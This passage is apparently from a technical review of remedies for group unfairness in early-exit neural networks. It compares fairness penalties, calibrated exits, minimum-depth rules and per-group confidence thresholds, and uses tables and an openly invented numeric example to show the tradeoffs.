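The remedies for exits differ in what they make equal, and only the fairness penalty has clear results for groups of people.

| Remedy | What it makes more equal | Data it needs | Main cost | Evidence on groups |
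|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalty at every exit | Features or predictions at each exit | Group labels in training | Retraining, sometimes accuracy | Tests on faces and skin disease |
| Better-calibrated exits | Confidence and accuracy overall, not between groups | Labeled examples | A little computation | None found |
| Minimum depth for everyone | The least computation an input can get | Error rates by group at each exit | Computation on easy inputs | None found |
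| A threshold for each group | Whichever measure the designer chooses | Each user's group, and labeled examples from each group | Larger gaps on other measures, legal risk | One test, by language |

#### Tested: a fairness penalty at every exit

Chiu and colleagues narrowed the gap in nearly all of their comparisons, though accuracy sometimes fell. The method doesn't control where inputs stop, so exit rates can still differ between groups. In *Toward Fairness Through Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*, adding exits without the penalty also helped, which is useful when the training data has no group labels.

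#### Tested only on average: better-calibrated exits

Meronen and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to every exit of a trained network, then average each exit's prediction with those of earlier exits. Later exits get more weight because they use more computation. For example, if three exits with weights of 1, 2 and 3 assign the same answer probabilities of 95%, 60% and 50%, the weighted average at the third exit is 61%, so the first exit's overconfidence has only a small effect. The method needs no retraining and improved both accuracy and calibration on three image datasets, but those tests didn't compare groups of people.

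Kubaty and colleagues define calibration by sorting inputs into sets and requiring an exit's probabilities to match the actual outcomes, on average, within each set. A set usually contains all inputs with the same top probability, but a developer could also sort inputs by protected attribute, which would define calibration within each group.

One proof shows that if all of each exit's probabilities are calibrated, and each later exit divides the earlier exits' sets of inputs more finely, the average loss within an earlier set can't rise at a later exit. So if no set mixes demographic groups, extra layers can't increase any group's average loss. But this wouldn't limit the gap between groups, and it would require many labeled examples from each one. Developers usually calibrate only the top probability, which doesn't provide the same guarantee when there are three or more possible answers.

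#### Proposed: a minimum depth

A designer could require every input to reach a certain layer before it can exit. In the earlier invented example, 70% of group A and 38% of group B, whose inputs are harder, exit after a quarter of the full computation. If those inputs instead exited halfway through the network, average computation would rise from 48% to 65% for group A and from 72% to 81% for group B. The computation gap would shrink from 24 to 16 points, but the gap in early-exit rates would stay the same.

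Requiring a minimum depth before exit would help only if the deeper exit made fewer confident mistakes. In Tiwari and colleagues' bird network, errors on mismatched backgrounds fell sharply only at the last layer, so a minimum of one or two blocks might add computation without helping the worst-performing group. A minimum depth could also widen the gap between groups in networks whose shallow exits are fairer.

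The skin-disease results improved with a higher confidence threshold, which gives some indirect support for a minimum depth. But images classified with very high confidence could still leave at the first exit, so the experiment didn't test a minimum depth directly.

#### Mostly proposed: a threshold for each group

Separate thresholds let a designer choose what to equalize, but they can't equalize everything at once. The table uses the same invented example, with an assumed last-layer accuracy of 95% on the inputs that reach it.

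| Goal | Threshold, A | Threshold, B | Early exits, A | Early exits, B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 88% | 88% | 70% | 38% | 97.9% | 90.2% |
| Equal exit rates | 88% | 71% | 70% | 70% | 97.9% | 81.1% |
| Equal reliability at the threshold | 79% | 98% | 81% | 7% | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| Equal overall accuracy | 58% | 99.7% | 96% | 1% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

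Equalizing exit rates lowers group B's accuracy by nine points, because more of its members get unreliable early answers. Making answers at the threshold equally reliable for both groups requires more computation for group B, which then uses about 95% of the full amount, while group A uses only 39%. Equalizing overall accuracy requires lowering group A's accuracy, because no threshold in this example raises group B's accuracy much above 95%.

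*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) develops a related theory for models that can decline to answer. The designer sets how often the model may decline for each group, and when the model answers, it must give every group the favorable answer at the same rate. By declining more often, the model can meet this condition and still be as accurate as a model without the condition. In an early-exit network, the declined inputs would go to later layers, whose answers might not meet the condition.

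Kaplan's separate thresholds for English and Chinese are the closest real test of setting thresholds by group, and they widened the exit-rate gap. A system can usually detect a text's language, but it would have to ask for or guess a person's race or disability status. Wrong guesses would give people the wrong threshold, and choosing a threshold by race could count as disparate treatment.

Training the model to be about equally accurate for every group before setting any threshold avoids the need to know each user's group. Jones and colleagues found that a single threshold worked much better on such models, but they consider it an open problem to train these models without much additional information, such as group labels.
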